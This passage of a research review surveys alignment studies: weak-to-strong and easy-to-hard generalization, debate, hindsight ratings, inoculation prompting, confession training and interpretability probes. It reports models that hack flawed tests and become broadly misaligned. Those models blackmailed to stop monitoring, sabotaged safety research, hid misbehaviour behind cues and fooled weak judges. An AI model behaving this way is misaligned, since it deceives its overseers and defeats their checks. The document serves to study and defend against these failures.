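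Even a reward model with a perfect PGR on this task could have learned people's mistakes, because the "correct" labels were people's choices. The team also measured only accuracy on pairs of answers and did not optimise a policy against the reward models.

### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

With unlimited data, a student trained only to match its teacher should match it perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. Part of the students' success therefore came from incomplete training. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy in reward modelling often rose at first and then fell, before it had seen all the data once. When Burns and colleagues stopped training at the best moment, the PGR rose by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language benchmarks. But they needed correct labels to find that moment, and a developer would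 not have them for questions that people can't answer.

They had more success with a change to the loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers. For an input $x$, let $f(x)$ be the probability that the student gives to "yes", $f_w(x)$ the teacher's label, and $\hat{f}(x)$ the student's own prediction turned into a definite yes or no. The new loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}(x)\big)$$

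where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. With $\alpha$ at zero, the student learns only from the teacher. For the largest students, the team raised $\alpha$ to 0.75 early in training. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this increased the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes.

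The change works only if the student's own predictions are better than the teacher's, because it would also reinforce the student's confident mistakes. When the two models were close in size, it helped little and sometimes did harm. In reward modelling, a different method raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the answers. Combining this method with stopping training at the best moment brought the PGR to between 30% and 40%.

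Fine-tuning on a weak teacher's flawed labels doesn't seem to erase what a model has already learned. On some of the language benchmarks, probes trained with correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after it was fine-tuned on the weak teacher's labels, close to the 82% achieved by full training on correct labels. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the network, even though the network's own answers were less accurate than the probe's.

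### Whose mistakes are easy to copy?

Larger students repeated their teacher's mistakes less often. Burns and colleagues warned that this may not hold for mistakes made by people, because pretraining on human text gives large language models practice at predicting people's mistakes but no comparable practice at predicting a small language model's.

To see how much this matters, the team made the teacher's mistakes easy to copy. They trained simple classifiers on the internal features that a language model computes for science questions. The teacher used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher exactly. The student ended up hardly more accurate than the teacher. When the labels instead contained random errors at the same rate, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When the team added random errors to the labels of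 a teacher that the student could reproduce, the student filtered out the random errors but kept the teacher's own, as expected from the count of 1,000 questions. It finished close to that teacher's accuracy but did not exceed it.

In a more extreme test with full language models, every prompt ended with the teacher's verdict, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could match the teacher's label just by repeating a word. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence-strengthening loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, though the student still did fairly well on some tasks.

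Evaluators don't normally write their verdict into the prompt, so this exaggerates how easy imitation is. It is more realistic for a chatbot whose users state their opinion before asking for the model's. Most human feedback probably falls somewhere in between, and imitating evaluators should get easier as models get better at predicting people.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out a version of this exactly, for students that learn by linear methods. Split the teacher's average squared error into $E_1$, the part that the student is able to represent, and $E_2$, the part that it isn't. Let $A$ be the error that the student would make even with correct labels. In the simplest case

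$$\text{teacher's error} = E_1 + E_2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + E_1$$

The student is more accurate than its teacher only if $E_2$ is larger than $A$. When $A$ is 1 and the teacher's error is 5, an $E_2$ of 3 gives the student an error of 3. If the student can represent all of the teacher's error, $E_2$ is zero and the student's error is 6. Two equally accurate teachers can therefore produce students with very different errors, and a student that can already represent all of its teacher's error gains nothing from being more capable.

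Li and Cai also show that a developer cannot always tell whether a student is better or worse than its teacher. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, the same teachers' labels and the same trained students. A student's squared error is lower than its teacher's in one world (8.25 against 11.25) but higher in the other (4.25 against 3.25). A developer can tell the two worlds apart only with correct labels. A few may be enough, but there are none for questions that nobody can answer reliably. The mathematics doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole language model, which changes the student's features.

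Burns and colleagues also worried that their students might have read human answers to similar questions in pretraining, so they ran a test with images. The teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The students used vision models that had learned from unlabeled images. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and another reached 64.2% against 74.9%, so they recovered 58% and 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and their ceilings. Some of the effect evidently survives without leaked answers. However, AlexNet's mistakes are no more like a person's than a small language model's are.

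### Correct labels, harder questions

Another line of research keeps the labels correct and makes the test harder than the training. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, ranked questions by several measures of difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. They gave models a small number of easy examples, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and tested them on hard questions. Their measure resembles the PGR, but its zero point is the same model with no examples at all:

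$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

The gap is the difference in accuracy on hard questions between training on hard examples and training on none. For Llama 2, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, easy examples in the prompt recovered between 70% and 100% of this gap. Easy examples helped less when the difference in difficulty was larger. On college questions in science, mathematics and computing, science questions for eighth-graders recovered 74% of the gap, and questions for third-graders, who are about eight years old, recovered 57%.

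When a tenth of the easy labels and a fifth of the hard ones were wrong, the model even did better on hard questions after training on the easy set than after training on the hard set. Hase and colleagues chose those error rates, but experts do make more mistakes on harder questions. A developer who drops the questions that evaluators often get wrong may therefore lose little accuracy, and would also remove much of the reward for repeating evaluators' errors.

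These results count against one form of the approval objective, because a model that had learned to answer as someone with a third-grader's knowledge would have failed the college questions. The results are still consistent with a model that predicts what a well-informed person would say, since well-informed people wrote the answer key. To distinguish that model from a truthful one, researchers would need questions on which experts make the same mistake, and an independent way to determine the correct answers. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to questions that people can hardly label reliably with any amount of effort, such as unsolved scientific ones. They also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining.

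For human-feedback training, it matters even more whether the evaluator can accurately judge answers to harder questions. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They gave their models both questions and solutions at levels 1 to 3, but only questions at levels 4 and 5. They trained some models to write solutions and others, the reward models, to judge whether each step was right.

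The models that wrote solutions generalized fairly well from easy problems to hard ones. On a test covering all five difficulty levels, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 32.2% of problems after training on the easy ones, compared with 35.4% after training on all levels. The reward models were more useful. They improved the choice among candidate solutions to hard problems, even though they had learned only from easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model trained against such a reward model solved 34.0% of the full test. With human supervision only on easy problems, this approach could beat two methods that trained on problems from every level: imitating solutions, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

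Sun and colleagues checked final answers against a key, so the rise in score shows that answers became more correct, not just more likely to be approved. But mathematics is a favourable case because an invalid step in algebra is invalid for the same reasons in easy and hard problems, whereas it isn't clear that the signs of a good short answer are also the signs of a good long-term plan.

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions, measuring difficulty with the rating system used for human players. Training usually helped on puzzles somewhat harder than the ones the models had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, the models did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

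### What later studies add

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the finding that students often surpass weak teachers, but they also identify more conditions under which students fail to do so. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students with weak teachers still perform worse than models trained on correct labels. It proposes using a network's internal activity to choose which of the teacher's labels to trust.

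*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses theory to reach a similar conclusion about overfitting, and advises against training the student for long. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its mathematical framework, fine-tuning on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answers no matter how much data is used, because both the original model and the labels are biased. It also reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

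The most worrying result for questions that people can't check is that students often did worse than their weak teachers when the test data differed in kind from the training data (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*). The experiments used images, text and human preferences. Having the student learn how much weight to give each of several teachers improved performance on unfamiliar data by more than 30% over other methods. But questions beyond people's ability are likely to differ from the training questions in many ways at once, and ordinary weak-to-strong training seems least dependable on such questions.

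Honesty might carry over better than accuracy on a particular task. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested ways to make models honest in a range of settings where models state things they believe to be false. The best techniques involved fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception and prompts that encourage honesty. This suggests that general training in honesty can reduce lies it doesn't specifically address. A falsehood that evaluators have repeatedly rewarded might be harder to remove, particularly if they would still mark it as correct.

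Hardly any of this work trains models on labels that contain people's systematic mistakes. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) observes that studies of weak-to-strong learning generally assume clean data, while in practice both the teacher and the examples it labels often carry systematic biases. The later studies also mostly use weaker models or mathematical constructions as teachers, so Burns and colleagues' concern about human errors remains largely untested. Burns and colleagues had suggested testing it directly by training the strongest available model on labels from third-graders and seeing whether it learned to answer like a third-grader.

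## Which changes to training make the intended objective more likely?

The training loss favours approved answers over true ones only where evaluators make mistakes that a model can predict. Developers can try to remove those mistakes, change what a model learns from a given reward, or look at more than the model's answers.

### Helping the evaluator

With model-written critiques, a critic model looks for flaws in each answer, and the evaluator reads its comments before giving a score. This is meant to help because confirming a flaw is often much easier than finding it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, for example, had only a few minutes to judge an argument about a long passage. If a critic model had flagged a quotation that didn't appear in the passage, they could have checked it in seconds.

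A critic model that is rewarded whenever the evaluator lowers a score can also learn to mislead, by inventing flaws in good answers. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge and each is rewarded for winning, so if one cites a quotation that doesn't exist, the other gains by pointing that out. Training then favours truthful arguments, provided that false claims are harder to defend than to refute. That seems likely when the decisive evidence is short enough to show the judge, but less likely when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning and neither debater can point to the step that fails.

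Even if this help corrects most of the evaluator's mistakes, it can still leave an incentive to simulate approval. In the example of 1,000 questions, suppose it corrects 40 of the evaluator's 50 predictable mistakes but misleads the evaluator, just as predictably, about five other questions. A policy that simulates approval still beats a truthful one, by 15 points instead of 50. The remaining mistakes may also be the hardest to remove, because a critic that learned from human text may share people's misconceptions.

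The corrected version of Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which the reward model could see the story, gives some indirect support for better equipping evaluators, but it did not test critiques or debate.

Better evaluation helps less when a model already seeks reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that developers could redirect such a model with a small amount of high-quality training, because it mainly has to update its beliefs about what earns a high score. If developers had always described their scoring honestly, describing the new scoring in the prompt might be enough. The model's work would improve, but it would still try to do well only in ways that somebody might check. Redwood Research worries most about research on AI safety, where poor work is hard to recognise. Højmark and colleagues point out that more varied training examples may not remove reward-seeking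 either, because a model that correctly predicts how its grader will score also does well on those examples.

### Waiting for the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators rate an assistant only after seeing how its advice turned out. A shopper who is told that a television has the right screen, for example, may be happy with the answer until the television arrives. In this method, the shopper talks to the assistant and chooses a product, a language model simulates what happens next, and the shopper then gives a rating. Simulating the outcome avoids exposing real people to the results of bad advice.

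Let $s$ be the state of the world after the conversation, including what each product can really do. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind, and $U(s,z)$ the benefit that the customer can expect from acting on it. In simplified notation, the two kinds of rating measure

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

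where $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is what the customer believes about the world and $P$ is what the simulating model predicts. The assistant's words change $z$. A lie can therefore raise the immediate rating by making the customer believe in a better product. It can affect the hindsight rating only through what the customer then does, as long as developers keep the conversation out of the simulating model's prompt.

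The main experiment used a simulated shop with three products. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase lacks a required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product was suitable scores 0.8. If no television in the shop has the required screen, a customer with an honest assistant scores 0 and is probably a little disappointed. An assistant that claims to have found one gets a better immediate rating, but the customer buys the wrong television and scores −1.

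Liang and colleagues trained a small Llama model to advise customers in a simulated shop. Training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but pushed their true benefit below zero. Training on hindsight ratings, which were given after seeing predicted outcomes, raised both and made the benefit positive. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice. The hindsight-trained shop model also did better on general tests of truthfulness, whereas training on immediate ratings made the original model do worse on them. A larger language model played the customer and predicted the outcomes during training, but hindsight training also left real participants in an online study better off and more satisfied.

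Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes, because its answers don't influence them, but it can still learn to exploit them. If cheap laptops break less often in the simulation than in reality, the assistant earns reward for recommending them. Hindsight also helps only when the consequences become visible. A buyer will notice a poor screen but may never learn that a security flaw let somebody copy their files. The shop is an easy case because a table lists the true features of every product.

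### When hacking leads to worse behaviour

A flaw in the scoring of one task can affect what a model does in others. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit flawed programming tasks in a production training setting became misaligned more broadly. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many kinds.

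One explanation is that pretraining text associates cheating with other misconduct. If training reinforces an act that the model classifies as cheating, it may also strengthen everything else the model associates with a character who cheats. Inoculation prompting is meant to break that link by stating in the training prompts that the hack is allowed. Hacking then follows the instructions, so it is no longer a sign of bad character. Developers remove the permission after training.

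*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude. But the model still learns to exploit the flawed task, so developers need something else to make it do the task properly.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both effects in an openly available setting. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and hinted in the prompt at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. Their evaluations tested, among other things, whether the model would use blackmail to prevent the use of a monitoring system, and whether it would frame a colleague to expand its own role. Models that learned to hack became clearly more misaligned, except those shown the sentence "Reward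 hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", which scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before the flawed training began, which would help if developers don't know where the flaws are. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix vulnerabilities. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates. After learning to hack, however, it was more misaligned than models that learned to hack without the documents or inoculation. Its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. The documents may have strengthened the association between reward hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it.

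In another experiment, documents that linked hacking to ethical stances did lead models to adopt those stances after they learned to hack. Creating a new association therefore seems easier than overriding an old one. What a model says about hacking also doesn't reliably predict how learning to hack will change it. The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed too, since Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit.

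### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Real training data usually mixes a few flawed tasks with many sound ones, and developers often train the model on good conversations afterward. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether these practices remove emergent misalignment or only make it harder to find. They fine-tuned models on code with undisclosed security holes, then asked unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly. They then asked the same questions with a cue that resembled the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

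| Training | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations (GPT-4o) | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near zero | 7.1% |

Training on good conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing them in, though these models were also trained on different amounts of each kind of conversation. In all three cases, a developer who asked only the ordinary questions would have missed most of the problem. Anthropic's researchers had found something similar in a more realistic setting. After their reward-hacking models were safety-trained on chat-like prompts, misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

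Inoculation prompts can become cues for the behavior they are meant to suppress. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that leads it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question has a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in that format. They then repeated the training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the persona when the model had no system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt brought the persona back nearly every time, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often did. When they trained with a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

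These experiments mostly trained models to imitate answers they had not written themselves, which may make inoculation look worse than it is in reinforcement learning. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own deliberately false trivia answers, the inoculation prompt triggered misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the false answers. In a separate test, including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Reward hacking may also be less strongly associated with evil than Hitler is, which would make it easier for a prompt to give it an innocent explanation. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that these differences may explain why Anthropic's results were better, but they did not test full reinforcement learning.

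### Learning to hack from correct answers

All of these models learned from bad examples, but in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) built a case where rewarding only correct outcomes wasn't enough. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a program could pass it only by including a special case for it. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant writing special cases, and the model wrote them 28% of the time.

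The team then discarded every program with a special case, using a language model as a judge and checking the results by hand. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining programs and the reasoning that led to them, but removed the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more often than it had before training. When they kept the system prompt in the training data, hacking fell.

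This is possible because training reinforced the reasoning as well as the program. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. One trace included the idea of adding a condition to get around the incorrect expectations, though the model then wrote the correct function. The system prompt instructs the model to reason this way, so training without that prompt teaches it to do so unprompted, which may lead to a hack on another problem.

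Training data can also pass one model's traits to another through patterns that seem unrelated to those traits, mainly when both models belong to the same family. To see whether this explained the result, the team trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, though, removing the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it, so hidden patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole explanation. The team had not trained a model on the programs alone, which would directly test the role of the reasoning. They also thought their setup was almost certainly not the cause of hacking in today's leading models.

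The result weakens the hope that perfect evaluators would be enough to teach a model the intended task. A reward for the final answer also reinforces the reasoning that came before it, including thoughts about how to satisfy a grader. In a sense, the experiment is inoculation in reverse, because it removes a permission that was in the prompt when the model wrote its answer. In later work that Dubiński and colleagues describe, Azarbal and others did the opposite to discourage hacking. They had a model answer under prompts that forbade misbehaviour, then trained it as if the prompts had allowed it, which taught the model to behave well even when misbehaviour was allowed.

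### A separate reward for honesty

The usual reward combines correctness, style, helpfulness and other qualities, so a model can score higher on some of them by being dishonest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately. After answering, the model is asked to write a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep its reward for cheating and earn more by admitting it.

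OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That seems to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. If it did so in 40% of cases, it failed to confess 11% of its violations, but that rises to 44% if it did so in only 10% of cases. OpenAI attributes nearly all of the failures to confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

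In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to fool the judge with its answers. The answers' scores rose while a stronger evaluator found them less and less accurate. Its confessions became more accurate over the same period, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that describing what happened is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will convince the judge.

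This is encouraging, but it depends on honesty being the easier strategy. Separating the two rewards removes a conflict between honesty and other goals, but the judge can still make mistakes. Suppose a research assistant has read only the abstracts of 12 papers and written a convincing review. If the judge can't see what the assistant opened, a false confession that it read all 12 in full may score as well as the truth. If the review has convinced the judge that the assistant read them, the truth will score worse. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes then applies to the confession as it does to any other answer.

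The separation also applies only to the reward. If developers use confessions to decide which behaviour to train away, a model that tries to avoid modification has an incentive not to confess. As OpenAI acknowledges, confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

Confession training changes the same weights that produce ordinary answers, so it could in principle make those answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that developers switch on only to question the model. Training the persona can't affect the main model while the adapter is off, but somebody still has to judge whether the persona is telling the truth.

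### Evidence from inside the model

The impossibility theorem for flawless feedback applies only to training that depends on a model's behavior. An honest model and an evaluation simulator should differ in their internal computations even when they give the same answers, because only the simulator needs to work out what the evaluator would conclude. The penalties proposed for the vault's reporter were an early attempt to use such differences. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents. Their theorem doesn't rule out this approach, but it doesn't show that the approach would work.

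A model's internal activity can provide information that the wording of a prompt doesn't. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied which prompts bring back misbehaviour that inoculation had suppressed. They fine-tuned small Qwen models on bad advice, using an inoculation system prompt that called the model a "malicious, evil assistant". The 7-billion-parameter models then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Other prompts produced rates in between.

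For each prompt, Kwon and colleagues recorded the network's internal state just before it began to answer and measured how close that state was to the network's average state on the training examples. They compared this measure with one based on the meaning of the prompt's text. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with how often a prompt brought the behaviour back. In the second task, inoculation had suppressed a tendency to write in capital letters.

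| Behaviour and model size | Internal state | Meaning of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A developer could use this method to search for dangerous prompts without guessing their wording. But it compares each prompt with training examples the developer already knows are bad. The results also come from one family of models and are only correlations, so they don't show that the internal state causes the misbehaviour.

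Detecting a falsehood is harder when nobody can check the answer. Developers usually train a probe on statements they can label, so it may learn to recognise what people would believe instead of what the model believes. The two match on every correctly labelled example, so those examples can't show which one the probe learned, and training on human feedback has the same problem. A probe can also fail when the kind of deception changes, as one apparently did on Wen and colleagues' misleading programs. The most useful tests therefore give a model a reason to say something it doesn't believe. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests a trained observer this way, including on 1,500 cases about whether a model shifts its ethical judgement towards the user's view. None of the test tasks match the observer's training.

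Apparent signs that a model believes something may be of little use for predicting its future behaviour. Jose and Stastny note that beliefs planted with synthetic documents often resemble real knowledge inside the network. But when they planted the belief that hacking is acceptable, hacking still made the model misaligned.

Using a detector in training creates a further problem, because the detector becomes another evaluator whose output affects the reward. Training then reinforces whatever the detector doesn't flag. That could be honesty or a form of dishonesty the detector misses, and developers can't tell which from its output. Developers can avoid this by using the detector only to audit finished models, but then they can't use it to correct a model directly. Audits can also select for undetected dishonesty to some extent if developers keep discarding models that fail and release the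 first one that passes.
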